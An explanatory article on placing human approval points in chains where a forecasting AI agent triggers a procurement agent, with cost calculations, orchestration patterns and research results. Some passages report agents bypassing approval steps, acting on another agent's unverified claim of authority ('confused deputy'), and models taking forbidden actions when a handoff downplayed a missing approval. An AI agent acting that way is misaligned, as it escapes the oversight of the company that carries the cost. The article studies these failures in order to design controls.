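# Where to put human approval when a forecasting agent triggers a procurement agent

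## How a forecast becomes a purchase, and what a person can approve

Procurement is buying what a company needs from its suppliers. Demand forecasting is estimating how much customers will want, so that buyers know how much to order. Companies have used software for both for decades, and more recently they have begun to give parts of both jobs to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and calls tools, such as a sales database or an ordering system, to reach a goal. Companies can also link these agents, so that a forecasting agent's output triggers a procurement agent, which negotiates with a supplier and places an order that no employee asked for.

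*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) points out that when an AI tool makes a mistake, the company is responsible, not the software. The company therefore has to decide where in the chain a person must give approval, and what that approval covers. Approving a price ceiling authorises something very different from approving one order, even if the audit log records both simply as approvals.

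### From sales data to delivery

An invented example lets the reader follow an error in dollars through the whole chain. A distributor sells a seasonal product by the carton. It orders every week at $20 a carton, sells at $32 and clears unsold cartons at $14. Forecast demand has a mean of 1,000 cartons and a standard deviation (a measure of how far actual demand tends to fall from the mean) of 200. The procurement agent may pay up to $21 a carton and spend up to $50,000 an order.

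The chain starts when the forecasting agent gathers past sales and other data that might affect demand, such as prices, promotions and the calendar. It then runs a model and passes on the result. The model may be an ordinary statistical one of a kind planners have used for years, with the agent fetching the data and delivering the output.

To turn a forecast into an order quantity, a planner or a program has to account for the stock already in the warehouse, the lead time (the wait between ordering and delivery) and the cost of guessing wrong in each direction. The distributor loses a profitable sale when it runs short and sells below cost when it has too much. Those two losses need not be equal, so the right order may well differ from the mean forecast. Many companies also hold safety stock, extra inventory in case demand exceeds the forecast. In Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of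 merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), a manager at the data company Crisp describes software that helps grocers decide how much fresh produce to order each week, across hundreds or even thousands of items.

The next step is the handoff, in which one agent passes work and data to another. The trigger is the event that starts the procurement agent without a person's request, such as a new forecast or stock dropping below a set level. The orchestrator, a separate program or agent, decides which agent runs next and with what data.

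The next step is negotiation. Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, an extract from IEEE Spectrum, describes the process used by Pactum, which sells negotiation agents. A retailer wants new outdoor furniture, calls for bids and receives offers. The system analyses the requisition (the internal request to buy) together with earlier requisitions of the same type, and can also use data on market prices and the supplier relationship. A chatbot then sends the bidders perhaps three versions of the terms, and each bidder says yes or no. If the agreed terms fall within a target range, the purchase goes ahead. Otherwise, the bargaining continues.

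The distributor makes a commitment when it takes a step that creates an obligation to the supplier or that it cannot cheaply undo. Usually that step is accepting a supplier's offer. The purchase order, which tells the supplier what to deliver, when and at what price, may follow that acceptance or may itself create the obligation, depending on the contract. Delivery and payment come later, and the week's sales become data for the next forecast. Fixing a mistake before the commitment takes somebody's time, but afterwards the distributor may have to pay to cancel the order or sell off the surplus at $14.

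Published accounts tend to describe forecasting and purchasing separately. Crisp's software ends with a quantity, and the furniture example begins with an existing request. Pactum's Dan Tunnicliffe links the two in Procurement Magazine (2025), noting that manufacturers and retailers often hold forecasts alongside past prices and volumes for thousands of products, and calling these good data to negotiate with. If so, a forecast can both set the quantity and serve as a bargaining argument about future volume, and a bad forecast would distort both.

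### What a person can approve

An approval point is a step where the workflow stops until a person accepts, edits or rejects something. In the distributor's chain, the person could be reviewing any of five things.

| What the person approves | In the distributor's case | What can go ahead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The limits | $21 a carton, $50,000 an order | Every negotiation and order inside them, until someone changes them |
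| The forecast | Mean 1,000, standard deviation 200 | The order calculation, and any other work that uses the same forecast |
| The order quantity | The number of cartons for the week | A negotiation for that number, at a price nobody knows yet |
| An offer | Price, quantity and payment terms, before they reach the supplier | One message, which the supplier may accept |
| The final contract | The agreed terms, before the company accepts them | One commitment |

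If the supplier can accept the offer as it stands, sending it may already commit the company, and reviewing the final contract would then be too late to matter.

A buyer who reviews the final contract sees the settled terms and can compare the price with the ceiling, but cannot judge whether the quantity makes sense unless the request also shows the forecast and stock figures behind it. A planner who approves the forecast does not know the price. These are often different people with different expertise, so one person's approval cannot replace the other's. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is free to buy software, but the IT department may still have to review how the vendor handles the company's data.

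Unlike the other items in the table, limits are parameters, which are values that govern many later actions. Safety-stock levels and quantity caps are also parameters. A limit is a parameter that the procurement agent may not exceed. Standing approval means that a person approves limits once and they then cover many actions. Per-action approval means that a person approves each order, offer or tool call individually. According to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, Walmart shoppers who let an AI agent shop for them will have a similar choice between setting a spending limit and requiring approval for each transaction.

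The difference is modest for one shopper but much larger for a big company, because a standing approval has no built-in limit on the number of actions it can cover. Fortune (2021) described how Pactum set up its software for a corporate client. The client answered questions about the price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees it wanted, which of these it would trade against each other, and its absolute limits. The software then negotiated. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* (2023), which drew on interviews with managers at companies including Maersk and Walmart, found the same sequence. Business heads and buyers define acceptable trade-offs, such as a discount for earlier payment, and then "the buyer steps out of the process". A chatbot of this kind can run 2,000 negotiations at the same time.

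Nobody watches the 2,000 negotiations individually. The manager who agreed to trade early payment for a discount approved that trade for every supplier that accepts it, including suppliers the manager has never heard of. The customer is paying to avoid reviewing each deal. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* explains that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and that around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring enough buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than the negotiations could bring in. Having a person study every deal would bring back much of that cost.

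When the distributor's manager approves the $21 ceiling, the manager is probably thinking of the current price of $20, with a little room. The same approval also covers weeks when the market price has dropped and $21 is a poor deal, and weeks when the forecast is badly wrong. Neither limit refers to the forecast or directly sets a number of cartons. Raising the ceiling by a dollar would buy nothing that day and might look like routine maintenance, but it would change what the agent may accept in every later negotiation.

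A deterministic procurement tool gives the same result for the same inputs, so its offers are predictable, which is useful. But if it receives an inflated order quantity, it will try to buy that quantity every time. MIT Sloan Management Review's article describes automated procurement tools as deterministic, but it goes too far in concluding that this removes the possibility of surprises.

Some arrangements fall between the two kinds of approval. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that, for inland transport, Maersk awards a region to a supplier in advance, and a chatbot leads the negotiation over the terms of each job when Maersk needs that supplier.

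### Three stages of autonomy

Revilla and Saenz sort negotiation systems into three stages, and expect companies to move through them step by step.

In the *assisted* stage, the software does not interact with outside parties. One example is a multinational utility that uses a system from the legal-software company Luminance. The system finds a contract due for renewal, drafts the new one and may prepare the email, but does not send it.

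In the *semi-autonomous* stage, the system can accept clauses the company has already approved, or adjust prices within set limits, while people still make the critical decisions. Revilla and Saenz write that at Maersk, the AI got better prices after more rounds with a given supplier, and that a human expert approves the final agreement.

In the *fully autonomous* stage, the system handles the whole negotiation within its guardrails. Walmart's system negotiates, without human approval, the terms on which suppliers restock frequently purchased, low-margin items. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices uses a Luminance tool that marks up non-disclosure agreements by itself.

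For the distributor, an assisted agent would draft a message to the supplier and a buyer would send it. A semi-autonomous agent would bargain up to $21 and bring the result to a buyer to accept or reject. A fully autonomous agent would accept the deal itself. "Fully autonomous" therefore means that no person acts between the bargaining and the commitment, though people are still involved because somebody chose the $21 limit.

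The classification is useful, but it covers only the negotiation, not who checked the forecast or the quantity. One company could have a planner approve every order quantity and then let a fully autonomous agent make the purchase. Another could require an expert to approve every contract but take the quantities directly from a forecast that nobody has checked. The second company would rank as more cautious on this scale, though it might well be more exposed to a forecasting error.

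The article is also not quite consistent about the last stage, which is fully autonomous. Its advice on regulation, which cites European rules on human oversight of sensitive decisions, says that AI must not send contracts to suppliers without human approval. Such a rule would prohibit much of what this stage consists of wherever it applied.

### How the deployments stand in 2026

Newer reports agree that these systems are in use at scale but are much less clear about who approves what. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) states that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators on supplier deals with binding terms. In July, Procurement Magazine (2026) described Walmart's use of Pactum to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Modern Retail took its account of Walmart's negotiation agent from Pactum's website, and the Walmart spokesperson it quoted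 talked about freeing merchants from manual work. This supports the claim that the deployment continues but does not confirm that the same low-margin items still go through without a person involved.

In an interview in The AI Summit London's *The B2B Shift* (2026), Sourav Das, a senior product manager at Maersk, describes a platform that gives procurement managers recommendations for each country before they start looking for suppliers. He wants them to spend less time gathering information and more time deciding, so this product belongs at the assisted end. Speaking of industry generally, he also says that "agents are taking actions, not only making recommendations", and he names negotiation between agents as a trend for the coming year. It is unclear from the interview whether an expert still approves Maersk's final agreements. A company of that size can easily have all three stages running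 at once for different kinds of purchase.

Vendors now mostly let customers choose when a person must approve a purchase. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* tells prospective customers that their own team sets "the strategy, the limits and the approvals", and reports more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at the industrial company Honeywell. Vertice (2026), which launched an agent for software purchases in September, lets customers leave the whole process to the agent or review each round of offers. Amazon's marketplace for business software lets companies give agents a budget and set rules for which purchases go to a person. "If they want a human handoff on everything, fine," its vice president Matt Yanchyshyn told Shao, adding that the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails.

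Escalation means sending a case to a person because it falls outside the limits or fails a check. Duvo.ai, a European company in Modern Retail's report, works out a range of acceptable prices for each product and answers suppliers on the retailer's behalf. It escalates to the retailer if a supplier is angry or rejects too many offers. This rule is a sensible way to protect the relationship with the supplier, but it would do little for the distributor in a week when the forecast was far too high, because a supplier with an unexpectedly large order has no reason to be angry.

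Vendors disagree about how large a deal an agent should close alone. Vertice advertises that its agent has no limit on contract value. Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, which sells compliance software, told Shao that he expects agents to take over small, high-volume purchases entirely, and that deals of seven figures and up will always have a human in the loop. By Fitzgerald's standard, the distributor's weekly orders, none above $50,000, are closer to the purchases an agent would make without human review.

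## Connecting the agents

A developer can connect the distributor's forecasting agent to its procurement agent in four common ways. They differ in who or what starts the procurement agent, what information it starts with, and how easily an order can reach the supplier without going through the person who should approve it.

### A fixed pipeline

In a fixed pipeline, the developer writes the order of the steps into code in advance, so no agent chooses whether the next step happens. For example, every Monday the forecasting agent runs, a program turns the forecast into an order quantity, and the procurement agent takes that quantity to the supplier. The procurement agent receives whatever the previous step outputs, which might be a full forecast record or just a number of cartons.

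Pipelines are easy to pause because the gaps between steps are always in the same place, but developers have to add the pause. According to Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026), the basic sequential workflow in the company's toolkit for building agents has no built-in pause. Developers can turn on a fixed stop for human input between steps in the Python version, but have to insert their own component in .NET. *MarkovSim* (2026) presents a system of agents for engineering simulations with similar stops. An engineer approves the problem specification before the planning agent starts working from it, and approves the plan before the execution agent starts.

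Orders bypass an approval point in a pipeline mainly through branches. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of a workflow that sends a result either to automatic publishing or to human review. The distributor might similarly send only orders above 1,500 cartons to a planner. An order for 1,400 would then go through without review, even in a week when 900 was the right number. Most orders would be approved simply because they fell below the threshold, which a developer may have picked just to get a test running.

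### An event trigger

An event trigger is a rule that starts the procurement agent, for example on a low-stock alert or at six every morning. Whoever wrote the rule decided that the agent would run, and different people may have written different rules. The agent receives only the data that comes with the event. A low-stock alert might contain only a product code and a stock count, so the agent would have to look up the forecast itself and might find an old one.

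The developer can add a pause for approval between an event and the agent, but it applies only to that trigger. Suppose a planner approves every new forecast before it starts the procurement agent, and a warehouse manager later adds a low-stock trigger that starts the same agent directly. The planner never sees the orders from the new trigger, yet an auditor who looked only at the first workflow would find the approval point intact.

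Software may also send the same event again if a connection fails, and the distributor could end up with two orders for 1,000 cartons. Each would cost about $20,000, which is under the $50,000 limit on a single order. Guidance on Microsoft's community site is to make steps idempotent, which means that repeating a step has no further effect, and to use correlation IDs, which link the messages that belong to one job. If each week's purchase had its own ID, the ordering system could reject a second order with the same ID.

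### A central orchestrator

An orchestrator calls the forecasting agent, gets the result back and then calls the procurement agent. Akka's *AI orchestration patterns* explains that the developer can fix this sequence in code or let a model choose it. With a fixed sequence, the orchestrator behaves much like a pipeline. When a model chooses, the procurement agent runs because the model selected buying as the next step, and it might select something else on another run. The procurement agent receives what the orchestrator passes on, which may be a summary of the forecast rather than the forecast itself.

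In Microsoft's toolkit, developers can mark a tool as requiring approval, so that the workflow stops before an agent uses it. This is more reliable than instructing the orchestrator to ask first, because the workflow stops however the agent reached the tool. But the requirement covers only that tool. If placing an order needs approval and sending an email does not, the procurement agent could accept the supplier's offer by email and commit the distributor before anyone receives an approval request.

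The procurement agent might also treat the orchestrator's instruction as permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a "confused deputy" failure, in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies. The report recommends checking authority again at every privileged action and never accepting another agent's output as proof of authority. If the orchestrator reports that planning has approved the order, the ordering system should look up that approval itself.

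In March, Pactum (2026) launched a Requisition Alignment Agent that starts other agents. It works inside purchasing systems such as SAP and Coupa, where it checks that an incoming request is complete and complies with policy, compares prices with approved lists and confirms preferred suppliers. It also assesses whether there is anything worth negotiating before it activates the negotiation agents. Buyers can still choose to negotiate themselves.

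This is the vendor's account, and Pactum does not explain whether activation depends on fixed rules or a model. The one customer it quotes, the head of procurement at SUEZ UK, praises the pilot but gives no figures. As described, the agent would stop a request that named the wrong supplier or a price above the listed one. It would be much less likely to stop an inflated order from the distributor, because a request for far too many cartons can be complete, compliant and correctly priced.

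Pactum adds that the agent can correct discrepancies automatically or flag them to buyers. A flag lets the buyer step in, but an automatic correction could alter a request that somebody had already approved, so the buyer would need to see what changed.

### A handoff that the agents choose

In the fourth pattern, which Microsoft calls handoff orchestration, each agent chooses which agent acts next. The developer declares which agents take part and which transfers between them are allowed. For each allowed transfer, the toolkit gives the sending agent a tool with a short description of when to use it, and the agent calls the tool to pass control. The distributor's forecasting agent might have a tool described as "stock needs replenishing", and would start the procurement agent whenever its model interpreted the situation as matching that description.

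The procurement agent sees the whole shared conversation, which gives it plenty of context, including forecasts that the forecasting agent has since discarded. This also brings internal remarks into negotiations with suppliers. A supplier who learned that the distributor will run out of stock on Thursday would have little reason to lower the price. Reid and colleagues advise giving an agent only the information it may pass on.

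By default, the workflow pauses when an agent finishes its turn without handing off to another. That suits a customer-service chat, where the person is waiting for an answer, but it is nearly the opposite of what the distributor needs. When the forecasting agent hands off directly to the procurement agent, the workflow does not pause.

If a developer using the Python version declares no permitted transfers, every agent can hand off to every other. If the distributor also has a planning agent that asks a human planner to approve quantities, the forecasting agent can then skip it and hand off directly to procurement. Deleting the direct connection from forecasting to procurement makes this impossible, whereas telling the forecasting agent to consult planning first only makes it less likely. Microsoft recommends a fixed pause when a person should always inspect the result, and a handoff when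 the agent should decide whether anyone needs to. This is a good argument for using the fixed pause at a step that leads to a purchase.

### How often public workflows include an approval

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, looked for human approvals in 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform for building automations by connecting blocks. They used the configuration files, which record settings that the diagrams may leave out, such as how often a workflow checks for new email.

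The researchers turned each file into a map of connected steps and labelled the steps that used an AI model, acted on an outside service, contained workflow logic or needed a person. To count a step as human control, they required a stronger sign than a word such as "review", for example a dedicated approval step or the phrase "wait for approval". They then followed the connections forward from every model step, for up to six steps, to see whether the output could reach an external action and what lay in between.

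| What they found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval on at least one path to an external action | 167 | 2.78% |
| Workflow logic on at least one path, but no human approval | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Paths to an external action with neither | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path from a model to an external action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model step that they could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

If we count only the 4,268 workflows in which a model's output could reach an external action, about 3.9% had a detected human approval.

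Even that figure is generous, because the labelling rule put a whole workflow in the first row if just one path had a human approval. A template that asked a person before sending an email but placed orders without asking would count as human-approved. Similarly, a workflow in the second row may contain direct paths. "Workflow logic" covers steps that check the output as well as steps that only reformat it or sort it into folders.

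Other limits could make the figure too high or too low. The search did not reach actions seven steps away, and its strict criteria for human control may have missed some custom-built approvals. Tang and colleagues checked 200 workflows by hand and report that their software had captured the paths correctly. But public templates are often demonstrations, and a company may add approvals before using one. The files also show what a workflow could do, not how often it does it, and most of the external actions were unrelated to buying. The study is decent evidence that people who share agent workflows rarely build in an approval, but weak evidence about what large procurement departments do.

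In the template that comes close to purchasing, a model extracts the amounts from invoices that employees upload to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Ordinary code then cleans up the result, looks for duplicates and compares it with a database, and a person decides the ambiguous cases. These checks catch malformed or repeated entries, but they do not fully compare the extracted amount with the original invoice, so a plausible wrong number could pass. Another template records each approval request as approved, rejected or timed out, and sends timeouts to a manager. The distributor would need a similar rule, because otherwise an order could get stuck or, worse, go through without approval while a planner is on holiday.

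An auditor could use a stricter version of the tracing method that follows every path, however long, from the forecast to every tool that can make a binding commitment for the company, and checks each path separately.

### What the handoff message should contain

However the developer connects the agents, the procurement agent can use only the data it receives or can look up. If it receives a message such as "order about 1,000 cartons for next week", it has to guess the rest. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed set of fields. In their example, a travel assistant passes a plain-text request to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would find the airport and cabin class fields empty, and would stop and ask.

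For the distributor, the message needs at least five fields besides the product, the quantity and the week.

| Field | Example | What the procurement agent cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast distribution | Mean 1,000 cartons, standard deviation 200 | Whether a larger order at a lower price is worth the risk |
| Data cut-off | Sales up to midnight on Sunday | Whether the forecast takes account of the latest sales or a promotion cancelled on Monday |
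| Model version | Version 12, in use since 1 September | Whether a jump in the forecast reflects customers or new software |
| Reason for any change | Up from 900 because a promotion starts next week | Whether anything in the business explains the jump |
| Expiry time | Friday at 17:00 | Whether the forecast still holds when the supplier finally replies |

Developers are probably most tempted to drop the distribution field, because the order needs only one number. Suppose the supplier offers a discount on orders of at least 1,400 cartons. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000, the chance that customers will want at least 1,400 is about 2% with a standard deviation of 200 and about 21% with a standard deviation of 500. An agent that receives only the mean can't calculate that chance.

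Ordinary code can reject a message with an empty field or an expired forecast, but it cannot verify that the stated reason is true. An agent might write "promotion" because promotions usually explain a jump, so the reason field should point to an entry in the promotions calendar that a program or a person can look up.

Some forecasts also come with a condition, such as not ordering until a planner has confirmed the promotion. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how such conditions survive a handoff. In 1,296 runs of invented office tasks, one AI model correctly identified an unmet condition, and a handoff passed the work to a second model, which chose an action. When the handoff stated the condition in full, the second model never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the missing approval for someone later in the process to resolve, the second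 model chose a forbidden action 60.8% of the time. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, most of which no longer presented the condition as binding, and ran each one twice. The models chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When the researchers added four fields (a stop status, the unmet condition, the person responsible and a permitted alternative), the rate fell to zero. With only the stop status missing, it was 7.0%.

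The 85.2% rate is higher than a careful company should expect, because the basic set-up had the second model treat the handoff as authoritative and not stop for caveats alone. Prompting it to check authorisation cut the rate to 1.6%, though the handoffs were just as bad. Still, the four fields are easy to add. The distributor's message could read: "Do not order. The promotion is unconfirmed. The planner needs to confirm it. Meanwhile, send the planner a reminder."

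Fixed fields can leave out information the next agent needs. *MarkovSim*'s agents omit their internal reasoning from each handoff, which keeps the message short but loses anything that doesn't fit the fields. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines coding agents that take over another agent's unfinished task. In one task, only structured notes led to a solution. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the earlier work had passed its tests, and the new agent failed, although it succeeded when given a free-text summary or the full record. A sensible compromise for the distributor is to keep the fields and add a short free-text note with a link to the underlying data. The procurement agent should verify the note.

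### Handoff failures in a simulated company

A well-designed message helps only if an agent sends it to the right recipient at the right time. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks in a simulated company of 11 agents across six departments. Each agent could use only the tools for its own role and had to ask others to do the rest.

They do report handoff failures, which they call a central source of error. Sometimes an agent never contacted the colleague it needed, or asked for an article to be published but did not send the text. One agent asked a tester to change a file in a branch (a separate working copy of the code) that did not exist yet. It created the branch afterwards but never repeated the request.

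The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of all tasks. On the multi-stage operational tasks, it got 78% of the individual stages right but completed only half of the tasks. In operational tasks with three stages, 77.3% of runs got the first stage right, 61.4% got the first two right and 24.5% got all three right. Only about 40% of the runs that got the first two stages right also got the third right. Handoffs don't explain all of the failures at the last stage, since agents also made errors such as giving the wrong name for a calendar.

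An agent's success seems to depend partly on the agents upstream. The agent that maintained the company's help articles succeeded 64.4% of the time when the task began with it, and 34.4% when the task began with the human-resources agent. The tasks were not identical, so some of the gap may be due to harder work, but Yu and colleagues often found that an earlier agent had left something out.

These results apply only partly to the distributor. The benchmark's procurement agent checks requests against written policies and never bargains with a supplier. None of the tasks starts from a demand forecast. The benchmark also used models available by May 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

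One of the errors would be expensive in purchasing. When told to update an existing record, several models searched for it with the wrong kind of identifier, found nothing, created a new record, and treated it as the original. If the distributor's forecasting agent sent a correction from 1,300 cartons to 1,000, a procurement agent that made the same mistake would place a second order without cancelling the first.

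## Tracing how a forecast error becomes a bad order

An agent can fill in every field of a handoff message correctly and still pass on a bad forecast. The cost of the mistake depends on how a program turns the forecast into the number of cartons to order.

### Calculating the order quantity

The distributor buys for one week and clears any unsold stock, so it can use the newsvendor model. The model is named after a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to buy before knowing how many people will want one.

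The model uses two costs. The underage cost, Cu, is the $12 profit the distributor loses if it orders one carton too few, because it could have bought that carton for $20 and sold it for $32. The overage cost, Co, is the $6 it loses if it orders one carton too many, because it pays $20 for the carton and clears it at $14.

Suppose the distributor has already decided to order Q cartons and is considering one more. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand turns out to be Q or less. The extra carton earns $12 with probability 1 − F(Q) and loses $6 with probability F(Q), so it is worth ordering as long as

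12 × (1 − F(Q)) > 6 × F(Q).

The two sides are equal when F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co) = 12/18 = 2/3. The best order therefore covers demand in two weeks out of three, which makes it the 2/3 quantile of demand. On a bell curve, this is about 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the distributor should order 1,000 + 0.43 × 200, or about 1,086 cartons.

The order is above the mean because running short costs twice as much per carton as having too many. If the clearance price fell to $8, both costs would be $12 and the best order would be 1,000. The best order also depends on how uncertain demand is. At the original clearance price, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 500, it would be about 1,215.

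If the forecast is right, small departures from the best quantity cost little. Ordering 1,000 cartons every week instead of 1,086 would reduce average profit by about $127 a week.

### A bulk sale that looks like growth

Now suppose one customer orders 600 extra cartons for a single event, bringing the week's demand to 1,600. The forecasting agent treats the jump as a trend, so it raises the next week's mean to 1,600 and leaves the standard deviation at 200. The same newsvendor calculation then gives 1,686 cartons. If demand returns to 1,000, the week turns out as follows.

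| | Correct forecast | Inflated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Order | 1,086 | 1,686 |
| Cost of the order at $20 a carton | $21,720 | $33,720 |
| Cartons left to clear | 86 | 686 |
| Profit for the week | $11,484 | $7,884 |

The 600 extra cartons lose $6 each, or $3,600 in total, which is almost a third of the week's profit.

People make the same mistake. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, describe a retailer who sees demand surge in one period, takes it as a sign of high future demand and places a large order. They regard this as rational, because high demand often continues. The forecasting agent can't tell from the weekly total alone whether it will. A customer-level record showing that one buyer accounted for all 600 extra cartons would help a great deal.

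### Why the limits miss it and what would catch it

At $20 a carton, the $50,000 limit allows an order of 2,500 cartons. The calculated order would exceed that only if the mean forecast passed about 2,414, nearly two and a half times normal demand. An order of 2,500 would comply with the limit and lose about $8,500 more than the correct order in a normal week. The limit does not depend on the forecast. The manager could lower it to $30,000, which would stop the order for 1,686 but also a good order in a week with a real promotion.

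The price ceiling doesn't help either. Suppose the supplier offers $19.50 a carton because the order is so large. The procurement agent saves $843 and the negotiation looks like a success, but the distributor is still $2,757 worse off than if it had bought 1,086 cartons at $20.

The easiest way to check a forecast is to compare it with the previous one. A program could escalate any change above, say, 30%, which would have caught this rise of 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600. Lee and colleagues describe similar limits in supply contracts at companies such as Hewlett-Packard and Sun, though those were meant to discourage buyers from inflating their orders. A buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and the last version becomes the order. A 30% rule would miss a gradual error, because three consecutive rises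 of 20% take the forecast from 1,000 to 1,728 without breaking the rule.

Comparing the forecast with a simple baseline would also catch gradual drift. After a single bulk sale, the median of the last eight weeks would stay near 1,000, and the average of the last four would rise only to 1,150. A forecast of 1,600 is far above both. But a baseline built from past sales doesn't account for next week's promotion, so the program would escalate many good forecasts. The comparison would also miss an error in the sales data, such as a database that counts every sale twice, because the error would distort both the forecast and the baseline.

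A program could also check the forecast interval, the range that should contain demand in most weeks, and escalate any forecast whose interval excludes typical recent demand. Here the mean is 1,600 and the standard deviation is 200, so the 95% interval runs from about 1,200 to 2,000. The forecast gives demand of 1,000 or less, which was normal until last week, a chance of about 1 in 740. One unusual week can't justify that much confidence. A maximum interval width would miss this error because the agent never changed the width, but it is still worth setting because a wider interval raises the order.

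Each of these checks will sometimes flag real growth, so a failed check should go to a planner rather than trigger an automatic correction. The planner may also get it wrong.

### How order swings grow up the supply chain

The supplier sees the order for 1,686 cartons but not the demand behind it, and may base its own purchases on that order. Lee and colleagues study this problem as the bullwhip effect, in which orders to suppliers vary more than sales to customers, and the variation grows at each step away from the customer. Procter & Gamble, for example, found that distributors' orders for diapers varied more than consumer demand could explain.

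The effect is clearest for a product the distributor keeps in stock from week to week. Suppose deliveries take two weeks, and each week the distributor orders enough to bring its stock, including cartons on the way, up to two weeks of forecast demand. The forecast is the average demand over the last four weeks. After the bulk sale, the distributor has to replace 1,600 cartons. The forecast has also risen by 150 cartons a week, so the two-week stock target rises by 300 and the order is 1,900. The supplier applies the same rule to the orders it receives.

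| | Customer demand | Distributor's order | Supplier's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of the bulk sale | 1,600 | 1,900 | 2,350 |
| Each of the next three weeks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The week after that | 1,000 | 700 | 100 |

The orders fall in the last row because the bulk sale has dropped out of the four-week average. One unusual week of customer demand makes the supplier's orders swing from 2,350 to 100.

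Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, derive how much this kind of rule amplifies ordinary random variation. If demand in each period is independent of the others, the lead time is L periods and the forecast averages the last p periods, then

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²,

where variance is the standard deviation squared. With L = 2 and p = 4, the ratio is at least 2.5, and a standard deviation of 200 in demand becomes at least 316 in orders. An agent that treats the latest week as the new normal is in effect using p = 1, which gives a ratio of at least 13. It would respond to the bulk sale by ordering 2,800 cartons, which at $56,000 would at last exceed the spending limit. The formula assumes that a buyer can return surplus stock for free, so the higher ratios are only rough guides. If the distributor never changed its target, its orders would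 simply equal the previous week's demand and there would be no bullwhip effect.

Automatic triggers make it easy to update forecasts and place orders more often, but frequency alone does not change the ratio. A daily trigger with a 14-day lead time and a 28-day average gives 2.5 again. However, if a developer switches from weekly to daily runs and leaves the forecast averaging the last four observations, those observations now cover four days instead of four weeks, and the ratio rises to 32.5 (L = 14, p = 4).

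Frequent ordering can also reduce the bullwhip effect. A company that combines its needs into one large monthly order sends its supplier a spike in demand, then weeks without orders. Lee and colleagues point to computerised ordering at Nabisco and McKesson, which made small, frequent orders affordable. The distributor could get this benefit without the extra amplification by ordering daily but changing its stock target slowly.

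Lee and colleagues identify two further causes of the bullwhip effect. When buyers expect a supplier to ration a scarce product in proportion to their orders, each orders more than it needs. When prices fluctuate, buyers stock up while they are low, so a procurement agent that keeps getting temporary discounts could make the effect worse. In their models, the effect arises even though every company acts rationally, so more capable agents would not necessarily remove it.

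### Experiments with language models that order stock

The calculations above use fixed rules. Since 2025, several research groups have let language models choose the quantities in simulations. None of the experiments described here involves bargaining with a real supplier or connects a separate forecasting agent to a procurement agent, and most of the models are small or older. The experiments are evidence about how models handle uncertain demand, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its own agents would make a bad purchase.

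Some models choose poor order quantities even when they are given the demand distribution. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), with bell-shaped demand, the best order was 184 units when the profit margin was high and 117 when it was low. GPT-4 ordered 181 and 176 on average, and LLaMA-8B ordered 154 in both cases. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gave five models a similar task and measured how close their orders were to mean demand, on a scale where 0 is the best order and 1 is the mean. GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.405. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias toward the mean.

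Sticking to the mean would cost the distributor the $127 a week calculated earlier, far less than the misread bulk sale. The distributor could avoid the problem entirely by leaving the calculation to ordinary code.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this division of labour on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 600 of which used sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. Each method's score is its profit as a share of what it would have earned by meeting all demand with no leftover stock. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's scores on three kinds of invented demand with known delivery times.

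| Method | Stable demand | Upward trend | One-off spike or dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics and a formula | 0.802 | 0.626 | 0.651 |
| Model alone | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.595 |
| Formula recommends, model orders | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.644 |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.668 |

The model recognised real trends much better than the simple statistics did, but when demand was stable it sometimes mistook random variation for a change. The last column is closest to the distributor's bulk sale. There, using the model to forecast and the formula to set the order did slightly better, but with only 48 problems in each column, the gap between 0.668 and 0.651 could easily be chance. The results support using a model to forecast, with checks for false trends, and a formula to set the quantity.

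That advice depends on reliable deliveries. When delivery times were random and a quarter of orders never arrived, methods that gave the model the final decision scored 0.353 and 0.385, compared with 0.218 when the model made the forecast and the formula set the order. The formula could not detect lost orders. In a separate classroom experiment, people who reviewed the model's proposed orders improved them on average.

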